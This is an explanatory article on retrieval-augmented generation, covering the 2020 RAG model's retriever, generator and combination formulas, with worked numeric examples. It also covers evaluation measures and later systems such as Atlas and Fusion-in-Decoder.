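# Retrieval-augmented generation: the 2020 design, its agentic successors, and how retrieval affects accuracy

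## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what is it for?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a language model writes with the help of passages from an outside collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's manuals, case law or the open web. A search component finds the passages that best match a user's question, and the model receives them along with the question before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it does not already hold.

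### What a language model holds, and what it lacks

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the network by running large amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions.

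Predicting text well requires knowing facts as well as grammar. Some models train on a variant of the task in which they fill a gap. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", which such a model completes with "pound". The model learns this fact during training and stores it in its weights, also called parameters, so researchers call the knowledge stored this way the model's parametric memory.

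Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested how well a language model can answer questions from memory. They trained T5, a Google language model, further to answer questions and gave it only the question. They compared this to a closed-book exam, so it is called closed-book answering. Larger versions did better. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, a fifty-fold increase in parameters, from 220 million to 11 billion, raised the score from 25.9% to 32.6%. On trivia questions, the same increase raised it from 23.8% to 42.3%.

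Making a model larger does not update facts that have changed since its training. When one test question asked who the secretary of state for Northern Ireland was, T5 answered James Brokenshire, but the reference answer was his successor, Karen Bradley. Updating a model's memory requires more training, and even that is unreliable. Roberts and colleagues point out that training does not guarantee that a model will learn a particular fact and provides no direct way to change or remove one.

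Other facts are missing from the model's training data. Tang and colleagues give the examples of a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. A company could continue training a model on its own documents, which is called fine-tuning, but this requires access to the weights, which the owners of many commercial models withhold. Fine-tuning also costs more as the number of documents grows, and it makes the model worse at some things it could do before.

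When a model answers from its weights, readers can't trace the answer to a source, and a model with no good answer will often produce a plausible one anyway. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) names costly updates and untraceable sources together as the key limitation that retrieval addresses. If the knowledge is stored as a collection of ordinary text, an editor can replace a document and a reader can check a passage. Lewis and colleagues updated their system by swapping its copy of Wikipedia for a newer one, without retraining. The collection can also be wrong, as they concede about Wikipedia, and the model may not use a retrieved passage properly.

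### One question through a minimal system

A retrieval system does most of its work before anyone asks it a question such as "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", an example from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020).

An engineer chooses a collection of documents, or corpus, and a program splits it into passages, also called chunks, which are the units the system searches and returns. Karpukhin and colleagues split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. In early trials, these fixed blocks worked better than natural paragraphs. But a fixed cut can fall in the middle of a thought, and engineers have since devised many more sophisticated ways to place the boundaries.

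Next the program builds an index, a data structure that makes the corpus quick to search. For keyword search, the index lists the passages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. For dense retrieval, the other main kind of search, it holds a list of numbers for each passage. The keyword index took about half an hour to build. For the dense index, computing the numbers took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and arranging them for searching took another 8.5 hours.

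When a question arrives, the retriever, the component that does the searching, scores passages against it and returns the best k, where k is a number the designer picks, perhaps 5 or 20. The system pastes these passages into the prompt, the text the model receives, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer from the passages. The generator, which is the language model, then writes the answer one token at a time. If one of the passages comes from the Wikipedia article on the Irish Sea, the prompt contains the words "Irish Sea", and the correct answer becomes a likely continuation. The model's weights do not change, so the system has to search again for the next user's question.

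### Keyword search and dense retrieval

The standard keyword formula is BM25, which came out of work at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s. For every word of the query, a passage earns

log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

and its score is the sum over the query's words. N is the number of passages in the corpus and n the number that contain the word, so the first factor rewards rarity. Among 21 million passages, a word that occurs in 100 of them carries a weight of about 12.3, and a word that occurs in a million of them about 3.0. In the second factor, tf is the number of times the word appears in this passage and L is the passage's length relative to the average. The factor grows with repetition but never reaches 1. With k₁ at 0.9, the setting of Karpukhin and colleagues, and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 0.53, two give 0.69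 and ten give 0.92, so a passage gains little by repeating itself. The setting b controls how much a long passage loses for its length.

Dense retrieval can match a question to a passage that shares no words with it. Neural networks called encoders turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in this case). Training adjusts the encoders so that a question's embedding lies close to those of passages that answer it. The retriever scores a passage by taking the dot product of the two embeddings, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. For a question with the embedding (2, 1), a passage at (3, 1) would score 7 and a passage at (0, 2) would score 2. The system computes the passage embeddings once, in advance, so it has to encode only the question when someone asks one.

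The question about England and Ireland shows how this helps. The top BM25 result was a passage about British Cycling that repeats the words "England" and "Ireland" but doesn't mention a sea. Researchers call such a passage a distractor because it looks relevant but does not help. The dense retriever returned the Irish Sea article, presumably because its training had placed "body of water" near words such as "sea" and "channel".

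BM25, by contrast, did better on "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" "Thoros" is a very rare word, and BM25 found a passage that credits Paul Kaye with the role. The dense retriever returned the biography of Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor who once played the explorer Thor Heyerdahl, because that passage is also about an actor and a role, and "Thor" is close to "Thoros". An embedding blurs the details that distinguish rare names, product codes and identifiers.

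Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the two rankings, which is called hybrid retrieval. Many also add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and one candidate passage together and scores the pair. This is more precise than comparing two embeddings made separately, but it is far too slow for 21 million passages because the model cannot read any of them until the question arrives. A reranker therefore only reorders the first hundred or so results.

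### Measuring search and measuring answers

Recall at k is the share of the needed passages that appear among the top k results. If a question needs two passages and the top five results include one of them, recall at 5 is 0.5. Karpukhin and colleagues report a looser measure, top-k accuracy, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer.

Unlike recall, nDCG@10 takes the order of results into account. Each relevant passage in the top ten adds 1 divided by log₂(rank + 1) to a total, which comes to 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.29 at rank 10. The score is this total divided by the highest total possible. If two passages are relevant, the highest possible total is 1.63. A retriever that puts them at ranks 1 and 4 gets a total of 1.43 and a score of 0.88. One that puts them at ranks 3 and 10 scores 0.48, although recall at 10 is perfect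 in both cases.

The traditional measure of answer accuracy is exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up. The usual scoring program converts text to lower case and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces, so "The Irish Sea." matches "Irish Sea", but "the Irish Sea, west of England" counts as wrong.

That strictness makes scores much less accurate when a model writes its answers freely. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 T5 answers that the program had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. Twenty differed from the reference only in phrasing, such as "April 15th" instead of "April 15". Another twenty were correct answers missing from the reference list, and seventeen were for questions that nobody could mark without knowing the date or the source article. After correcting for these cases, they put the model's accuracy at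 57.8%, whereas the best of their own T5 models had scored 35.2% on the same dataset by exact match. Exact match remains useful for comparing similar systems on the same questions, but it can be a very inaccurate measure of how often a system is right.

### Before the name existed

Systems that search for text and then answer from it are older than the term RAG. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built DrQA, which used a keyword formula to pick five articles out of some five million and then a neural "reader" to mark the words that answered the question. Only the reader was trained. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, introduced ORQA, which trained the retriever and reader together on pairs of questions and answers, after first pretraining the retriever to find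 the text surrounding a given sentence. Karpukhin and colleagues showed that a good retriever did not need joint training, since a thousand questions paired with suitable passages were enough to beat BM25 on Natural Questions. Guu and colleagues added retrieval to pretraining. Their system fetched documents before filling each gap in a text, and training raised the score of any document that made the right word more likely than expected. All of these systems answered questions by copying a span of words from a passage. Closed-book T5 could phrase answers freely, but it did not retrieve any text to base them on.

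Lewis and colleagues put a trained retriever in front of a model that generates text. In their paper, "RAG" refers to this particular model, which has two variants. The retriever's question encoder and the generator learn together from examples of questions and answers.

The meaning of RAG has since changed considerably. Tang and colleagues define it as a frozen language model, meaning one that isn't trained for the job, coupled with an outside corpus that a retriever searches. By this definition, a short script that pastes search results into a chatbot's prompt counts as RAG. On joint training, the current meaning is close to the opposite of the original, which matters when comparing results from different years. An accuracy figure from 2020 usually describes a small model trained with its own retriever, while a recent figure may well describe a large general-purpose model that had never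 been used with that retriever before.

### Who decides the steps

The minimal system above is a fixed pipeline that searches once for every question, uses the question's own wording as the query, and then generates an answer. In agentic RAG, the model decides these steps as it works. It can answer without searching, or it can write its own query, read the results, search again, and stop when it has enough information. A language model that runs in such a loop with one or more search tools is a search agent.

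The difference shows on multi-hop questions, where you need one fact to know what to look up next. An example is "Where was the actor who plays Thoros of Myr born?" A passage about Paul Kaye's birthplace may never mention Thoros, so a single search using the question's wording will probably miss it. An agent can search for the role, find Kaye's name, and then search for Kaye.

A system can search repeatedly without being agentic. If a designer writes two searches into the program, the system is still a fixed pipeline. Tang and colleagues base the distinction on who controls the sequence of steps, and they treat control as a matter of degree, since a model may decide only whether to search and leave the rest to the program. They also doubt that giving the model more control is always better. Each extra search takes time and money, and a fixed workflow may be both cheaper and more reliable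 for simple questions, such as the one about England and Ireland, which needs one search at most.

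## How did the 2020 system work?

Lewis and colleagues built their model from two parts that Facebook AI had already trained, a retriever and a generator. The retriever, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), searches the same 21 million Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues used when they introduced it. The generator, a language model called BART, reads the question together with each of the top k passages. The model then merges BART's predictions into one answer, using a different formula in each of its two versions, RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token.

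### The retriever and its index

DPR contains two copies of BERT, a neural network from Google that reads a whole text at once and produces a list of numbers for every token. One copy encodes questions and the other encodes passages, and each has 110 million parameters. Every text begins with a special marker, and DPR uses the 768 numbers that BERT produces for it as the text's embedding in the dot product.

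To train the encoders, Karpukhin and colleagues gave them questions, each with one passage that answers it (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). For each question, training reduces the quantity

−log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) )

Here s⁺ is the positive passage's score, and the sum is over the negatives' scores. The quantity approaches zero as the positive's score increases relative to the others.

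The choice of negatives made a large difference. With seven negatives per question, drawn from the positives of other questions anywhere in the training set, DPR put an answer among its top five passages for 42.6% of the Natural Questions development set. Drawing the seven from the same training batch raised this to 51.1%, and it takes little extra compute because the encoders have to embed those passages anyway. A batch of 128 questions supplies 127 negatives for each, which raised the figure to 55.8%. Adding one passage per question that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer raised it to 65.8%. These passages resemble the British Cycling distractor, and training on them teaches the encoders not to treat shared words as relevance.

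RAG's own training data doesn't identify the right passage, but its retriever starts from a DPR retriever already trained on many examples that do. Those examples come from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

The index holds about 16 billion numbers, 768 for each passage. (The paper's appendix gives the figure as 15.3 billion, apparently because it misprints 768 as 728.) It took up about 100 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and a later compressed version took up 36. Comparing a question with all 21 million embeddings would be slow, so the index links each embedding to its near neighbours. A search follows these links to embeddings closer to the question, though it can miss a good passage. Karpukhin and colleagues measured 995 questions per second on one server with an index of this kind. Lewis and colleagues could run the index on ordinary processors and use their eight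 graphics processors for the neural networks.

The system then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each passage's weight, written p(z|x) for passage z and question x, is

p(z|x) = exp(score of z) / Σ exp(score)

In the RAG code distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, the sum covers only the k retrieved passages. The exponential magnifies differences between scores, so two passages with scores of 7 and 2 would get weights of 0.993 and 0.007. Scores only about 0.41 apart would give weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

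### The generator

BART-large has about 400 million parameters, with 12 layers in its encoder and 12 in its decoder. The encoder reads the whole input at once, and the decoder uses the encoder's output to write text one token at a time. Mike Lewis and colleagues pretrained the model to repair damaged text (*BART*, 2019). They took 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text, shuffled the sentences within each document and removed 30% of the tokens, replacing each missing stretch with a single blank. BART had to reconstruct the original, which required predicting how many tokens were missing as well as which ones. Answering from a passage is a similar task, because the output reuses parts of the input in a new form.

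The system joins a passage to the question and gives them to BART as a single text. In the version that Hugging Face's *RAG* documents, this text consists of the Wikipedia article's title, a slash, the passage, a double slash and the question, in that order. By default, it can have up to 300 tokens.

BART reads each retrieved passage separately. If the retriever returns five passages, BART processes five inputs, each containing the question and one passage, and makes five sets of predictions. The system then combines these predictions arithmetically. Facebook AI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020), a blog post announcing the model, calls this late fusion. The minimal system described earlier instead puts all the passages into one prompt, and the language model combines them.

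### The document as a hidden variable

A training example consists of a question x and an answer y. It does not identify the passage z that the answer should come from. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a hidden or latent variable, and they deal with it by adding up over all its possible values:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

Lewis and colleagues call the 100-word passages "documents". To get the probability of an answer, the system takes the answer's probability given each document, multiplies it by the probability of that document, and adds up the results. The full sum would require running BART 21 million times per question, so the system sums over only the top k documents, with k set to 5 or 10 in training. Guu and colleagues, who had already used the same sum, consider this approximation reasonable as long as nearly all the other documents have a probability close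 to zero.

An answer consists of several tokens, y₁, y₂ and so on. BART gives the probability of each one in light of the question, the document and the tokens before it. Lewis and colleagues combine these probabilities in two ways, where Σ adds over the retrieved documents and Π multiplies over the tokens of the answer:

RAG-Sequence: p(y|x) ≈ Σ [ p(z|x) × Π p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

RAG-Token: p(y|x) ≈ Π [ Σ p(z|x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

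RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer under each document and then averages over documents. RAG-Token averages over documents separately for each token and then multiplies the averages. The weights p(z|x) stay the same throughout because the system searches only once, before it writes anything.

### A worked example

Suppose the retriever returns two documents with weights 0.6 and 0.4, each containing half of the correct two-token answer. Given the first document, the generator assigns the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Given the second, it assigns them 0.1 and 0.9.

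For RAG-Sequence, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the first document and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under the second. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.09.

For RAG-Token, the first token has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the second has 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Their product is about 0.24.

Multiplying out the RAG-Token formula shows where the extra probability comes from. It is equal to a sum over every way of assigning a document to each token:

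| Source of first token | Source of second token | Weights | Token probabilities | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | Document 1 | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0324 |
| Document 1 | Document 2 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.1944 |
| Document 2 | Document 1 | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0024 |
| Document 2 | Document 2 | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0144 |

About 80% of the total comes from the second row, where each document supplies the token it supports. RAG-Sequence has no such row because one document must account for the entire answer.

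RAG-Sequence does better when one document contains all the information the answer needs. Suppose the retriever gives two documents probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the answer is two tokens long. If the first document gives each token a probability of 0.9 and the second gives each 0.1, RAG-Sequence assigns the answer a probability of 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. RAG-Token assigns it 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.34, because the unhelpful document lowers the average at every token.

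Mixing documents can also combine details that don't belong together. If two documents are about different actors, RAG-Token can give a fair amount of probability to one actor's first name followed by the other's surname. BART takes the first token into account when predicting the second, which should make such errors less common, but the formula doesn't rule them out.

The two formulas are identical when the output is a single token, as in Lewis and colleagues' fact-checking task, where they represented each possible verdict on a claim as one token.

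### Tracing a token to its document

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much each document contributed to each token. In the example, the first document contributed 0.54 of the first token's 0.58, or 93%, and the second document contributed 0.36 of the second token's 0.42, or 86%. These shares are the documents' posterior probabilities, meaning their weights after taking the output into account, while the retriever's original weights are the priors.

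Lewis and colleagues plotted the posterior probability of each retrieved document as RAG-Token wrote a clue in the style of *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show in which contestants identify something from a statement about it. The retriever returned five documents for the input "Hemingway". One mentioned *A Farewell to Arms*, and its posterior dominated when the model wrote that title. Another mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, and its posterior was high when the model wrote "Sun".

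After the first token of each title, however, the posteriors evened out, which suggested that the model no longer depended on a particular document. To check this, Lewis and colleagues gave a BART model without retrieval the opening words of the clue, as far as "The Sun", and it completed the title correctly. It also completed the other title when given the clue up to that title's first word, "A". Both titles were already in BART's weights, and the retrieved documents had mainly prompted the model to generate them. A high posterior for one token is therefore only weak evidence that the rest of the phrase came from the same document.

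The priors are easier to obtain than the posteriors, and the two are easy to confuse. Hugging Face's online demonstration displayed the priors. When a user asked on the company's forum how to get the posteriors (PereLluis13, in *RAG Example and Word-Level contributions*), one of the developers explained that you have to run BART's decoder again and then apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior by the probability of the answer given that document.

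### Training without labelled documents

For each question and answer in the training data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the summed probability, −log p(y|x). In the worked example it would be 2.41 for RAG-Sequence and 1.41 for RAG-Token. Training adjusts the question encoder (110 million parameters) and BART (406 million) together to reduce the total loss. When a question in Natural Questions had several accepted answers, Lewis and colleagues trained on each one separately, which improved accuracy slightly.

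It may seem odd that a retriever can learn which documents to fetch when nobody labels the right ones. The explanation lies in the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each number in the system. Guu and colleagues worked it out for a document's score. In each step, training pushes the score of document z up or down in proportion to

r(z) = [ p(y|x, z) / p(y|x) − 1 ] × p(z|x)

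The fraction compares the probability of the correct answer given this document with its average over all the retrieved documents. If the probability is above average, r(z) is positive and the document's score rises; if it is below average, the score falls. Multiplying out the brackets simplifies r(z) to the document's posterior probability minus its prior.

Suppose two documents have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 under the first and 0.8 under the second. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. For the second document, r is (0.8 / 0.38 − 1) × 0.4, or about +0.44, and for the first it is about −0.44. If one step changed the scores by these amounts, the second document's weight would rise from 0.4 to about 0.62, and the probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.38 to about 0.53. Real steps are much smaller but go in the same direction.

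This calculation applies directly to RAG-Sequence. For RAG-Token, the difference between posterior and prior is calculated at each token, and the differences are summed. In the earlier example, where each document held half of the answer, the first document's difference is +0.33 at the first token and −0.46 at the second, for a total of −0.13. This moves the two documents' weights towards equality, where the probability of the answer is highest, at 0.25. RAG-Sequence would leave the weights unchanged, because both documents give the whole answer the same probability.

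The search step has no useful gradient, because each document is either in the top k or not. Hugging Face's code works around this by searching with a copy of the question embedding that is cut off from training, then recomputing the retrieved documents' scores from their stored embeddings and the original question embedding. These scores have a gradient, so the error in the answer can reach the question encoder.

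The documents' embeddings stay fixed, so training can change the scores only by moving the question's embedding towards the documents that helped and away from those that did not. It does this by updating the question encoder's weights, so the embeddings of similar questions tend to move too. Documents outside the top k don't affect the update, but a shift in the question's embedding may bring some of them into the top k later.

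This kind of training needs a good initial retriever. Guu and colleagues warn that if the documents retrieved early on are unrelated to the question, the generator learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal and can't improve. Starting from DPR avoids this problem on questions like those DPR was trained on.

### Why the index stays fixed

Guu and colleagues had also updated the document encoder during pretraining, which takes much more computation because each update makes the stored document embeddings out of date. A second process, running on 16 of Google's specialised processors, re-encoded the whole collection about every 500 training steps, or roughly 400 times over 200,000 steps. When they refreshed the index 30 times less often, exact-match accuracy on the Natural Questions development set fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

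Lewis and colleagues avoided rebuilding the index by leaving it and the document encoder as DPR had made them. One build had taken Karpukhin and colleagues about 17 hours, so 400 rebuilds would take more than nine months. With a fixed encoder, one build is enough for any number of training runs and tasks. Guu and colleagues had made the same choice in the last stage of their work, when they trained their system to answer questions.

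The drawback is that the passage vectors cannot adapt to a new task. If DPR placed two passages close together because their difference did not matter for trivia questions, RAG's training cannot separate them and can only move the question's vector. Lewis and colleagues report that they got strong results without updating the document encoder. But most of their tests used the kind of questions DPR had learned from, so the results are weaker evidence for collections very different from Wikipedia.

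### Producing an answer

The formulas give the probability of any answer, but the system still has to find a good one. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each by a token, and retains the best few, so a beam of four keeps four candidates at each step.

RAG-Token can use either method unchanged because, like any other language model, it produces one set of next-token probabilities at each step. BART predicts the next token once for each document, and the system averages the predictions using the documents' weights.

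RAG-Sequence averages over documents only once an answer is complete, so Lewis and colleagues run a separate beam search for each document and collect all the answers. An answer found with one document may be missing from another document's results, so its probability under that document is unknown. Thorough decoding computes these probabilities by running BART again for each missing answer-document pair. Fast decoding treats them as zero.

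The shortcut can change the answer. Suppose the weights are again 0.6 and 0.4, and each search keeps only one answer. With the first document, answer A has a probability of 0.5 and answer B has 0.45, and the search keeps A. With the second document, A has 0.05 and B has 0.6, and the search keeps B. Fast decoding scores A at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and B at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it picks A. Thorough decoding adds the missing terms, which brings A to 0.32 and B to 0.51, so it picks B.

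Thorough decoding can require a lot of computation. If 50 documents each produce a different answer, it needs 2,450 extra runs of BART. This is manageable when the answers are a few words long, and Lewis and colleagues used thorough decoding with 50 documents and greedy search for RAG-Sequence on question answering. RAG-Token used 15 documents. For longer outputs, such as full-sentence answers and *Jeopardy!* clues, they used ten documents, a beam of four and fast decoding, after finding that thorough decoding brought no improvement.

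### The null document

Some inputs need no document, or have no useful one in the collection. Guu and colleagues had allowed for this by adding an empty "null document" to the retrieved ones. When none of the real documents helps predict the answer, the model can give the weight to the empty one and rely on its parametric memory.

In an appendix, Lewis and colleagues say they also tried including an empty "null" document, which needs a score like the others. They tested three ways of producing that score: learning an embedding for the document, learning a single constant score, and training a small neural network to predict a score for each input. None improved results, so they left the null document out to keep the model simple.

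The results also suggest that the model may not need a separate null document, meaning one it can retrieve when no real document would help. On MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions that often cannot be answered from Wikipedia, the model learned to retrieve one particular set of documents whenever a question was unlikely to benefit from retrieval. Those documents seem to have served the same purpose.

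In early trials on some tasks, such as story generation, the retriever came to return the same documents whatever the input. BART learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues call this retrieval collapse. They suggest that stories may depend less on specific facts, or that long outputs may give the retriever a less informative gradient.

Even if the null document had worked, the system would still have had to search, because it weights the null document only after retrieving the others. The 2020 model searches once for every input, while later designs can skip the search.

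## What did the 2020 experiments find, and what became of the design?

Lewis and colleagues tested RAG on short factual questions, *Jeopardy!* clues, full-sentence answers to search queries and fact-checking. On each task, at least one version of RAG did better than its generator, BART, used alone. Later researchers kept the searchable text collection, but most dropped the joint training and the formulas for combining documents.

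### Short factual questions

On the 3,610 test questions of Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5% on exact match and RAG-Token 44.1%. DPR's question-answering system, which copies its answer out of a passage, scored 41.5%. The closed-book T5-11B scored 34.5% in the RAG paper's table, slightly more than the 32.6% that Roberts and colleagues report for a model of that size. RAG has 626 million parameters, and the T5 model closest to it in size, with 770 million, scored 28.9%.

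When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, RAG still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that copies answers from passages would score zero. Hints in the passages and what BART learned in training may both have helped, but Lewis and colleagues did not measure their effects separately.

Some of RAG's correct answers were probably memorised from its training questions. Three months after the RAG paper appeared, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 of the Natural Questions test questions against the training set. For 32.5% of them, the training set contained a paraphrase with the same answer. One test question was "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set had "who does max voice in a goofy movie". They then scored several systems separately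 on repeated and new questions (exact match, %):

| System | Question repeated from training | New question, answer seen in training | Answer never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR with copied answers | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B, closed-book, with extra pretraining | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

Retrieval helped a great deal on questions with new answers, almost none of which BART alone got right. It made little difference on repeated questions, where BART alone came within about three points of RAG and the much larger T5 beat RAG. For someone with new questions, 25% to 35% is a better estimate of RAG's accuracy than 44.5%. Part of the drop may occur because those questions are harder, since common answers such as countries and public figures are more likely to appear in the training set.

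### Clues and fact-checking

For the *Jeopardy!* task, Lewis and colleagues trained RAG and BART on about 97,000 clues and had each model write a clue for a given answer. When the answer was "Washington", BART wrote "This state has the largest number of counties in the U.S.", but Texas has the most. One version of RAG wrote that Washington is the only state named for a president.

Human evaluators, who could look things up online, compared 452 pairs of clues from BART and RAG-Token. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. They rated both clues good in 11.7% of pairs and both poor in 17.7%, and reached no majority in the other 20.8%. (Lewis and colleagues give 17% for "both good" in their text, which would bring the total above 100%.) Evaluators also found RAG's clue more specific in 37.4% of pairs and BART's in 16.8%.

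RAG was more factual than BART about six times as often as the reverse, but in at least one pair in six both clues were poor. Retrieval can improve clues even when BART has already memorised the facts, as in the Hemingway example, where the passages mainly prompted it to produce the titles. One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Lewis and colleagues' paper would have preferred a comparison with GPT-2 or T5. Without one, the human judgments apply only to a generator of BART's size and training.

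In the fact-checking task, FEVER, a system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to tell. RAG labelled 72.5% of claims correctly, compared with 64.0% for BART alone. The best specialised system reached 76.8%, but its developers trained it on examples that identify the correct evidence, which RAG did not need. In 71% of cases, RAG's top passage came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence.

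### Which parts of the design mattered

Lewis and colleagues also trained versions of RAG with a different retriever. In one, they froze DPR's question encoder and trained only BART. In another, they replaced DPR with BM25. They measured these versions on development questions, so the scores differ a little from the test results. These are the figures for RAG-Sequence (on FEVER, the two RAG formulas are identical):

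| Retriever | Natural Questions, exact match | TriviaQA, exact match | FEVER, three labels, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.8% | 44.1% | 75.1% |
| DPR, frozen | 41.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| DPR, trained with BART | 44.0% | 55.8% | 74.5% |

BM25 did far worse than DPR on question answering, but the comparison favours DPR, which had already been trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Results from later tests on other collections are more mixed. On FEVER, BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because the claims are mostly about named people, places and things, which suit keyword matching.

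Training the retriever together with BART added 2.8 points on Natural Questions for RAG-Sequence and 5.7 points for RAG-Token. With a frozen retriever, RAG scored close to DPR's own question-answering system. A designer who could not train the retriever and BART together would therefore lose a few points but keep most of the benefit of retrieval.

Retrieving more passages at test time steadily improved RAG-Sequence's answers, but RAG-Token did best with ten. Training with ten passages instead of five made no significant difference.

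Lewis and colleagues never tested their decision to keep the document encoder fixed, although a reviewer had written that the reason was unclear and needed experimental support. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) later compared fixed and updated document encoders in *Atlas*, using a newer retrieval system. With 64 training examples from Natural Questions, updating only the question encoder scored 45.0%, and updating both encoders scored 44.3%. With 1,024 examples, updating both scored higher, at 47.0% against 44.9%. RAG had trained on about 79,000 questions, so it might also have gained from updating both.

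### Replacing the index

To test whether new documents could update the system's answers, Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between those dates and asked the RAG model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index, without retraining the model in between.

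| | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

The model's weights stayed the same but its answers changed with the index, so the index determined the answer to most of these questions. The 12% may be higher than the 4% because 2018 articles often still name the previous office-holder, while 2016 articles rarely name the next one.

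The experiment had no closed-book control, so it does not show how many of these leaders BART could have named on its own. If BART had no strong memory of an answer, the retrieved text had nothing to override. The questions were also few and simple, and about 30% of the answers were wrong even with the right index. Lewis and colleagues also replaced the entire collection at once. They did not test what the model does when one document has been corrected but others still contain the old fact, which often happens in practice.

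Izacard and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with a closed-book T5 as a control. They used 806 questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott plays for. They trained Atlas and T5 on 248 similar questions with 2017 answers. Atlas gave the 2017 answer 57.7% of the time with a 2017 index, and T5 gave it 12.1% of the time. After they swapped in a 2020 index, Atlas gave the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time and the old one 10.2%. T5 gave the 2020 answer 2.9% of the time.

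This confirms that the answers came from the index, but T5's memory of these facts was too weak to conflict with the text. Later experiments have tested what happens when a model has a strong memory of the wrong answer.

A newer index can lower the score. On Natural Questions, Atlas scored 64.0% with Wikipedia from December 2018, close to when Google's users had asked the questions, and 59.6% with the December 2021 version. The reference answers had stayed the same while Wikipedia changed, so a correct, up-to-date answer could count as wrong.

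### Reading many passages at once

One NeurIPS reviewer called retrieval for text generation "straightforward and certainly not novel", and another pointed out that RAG's DPR and BART components came directly from earlier work. Using existing components probably made the design easier to modify, because other researchers could replace one and keep the rest.

Researchers soon changed how the generator combines passages. In RAG, BART reads each passage separately and the system averages the resulting predictions, so BART cannot compare passages. This makes it harder to answer multi-hop questions, such as where the actor who plays Thoros of Myr was born. Even if the retriever finds both the passage that names Paul Kaye as the actor and the one that gives his birthplace, neither is enough by itself.

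*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) addressed this with a model called Fusion-in-Decoder. Its encoder still reads each passage separately, together with the question. The decoder then uses the encoder's output for all the passages at once as it writes, so it can connect the two passages about Kaye. Because the encoder never compares tokens from different passages, computing time grows in proportion to the number of passages. If the encoder read them all as one text, the time would grow with the square of the length.

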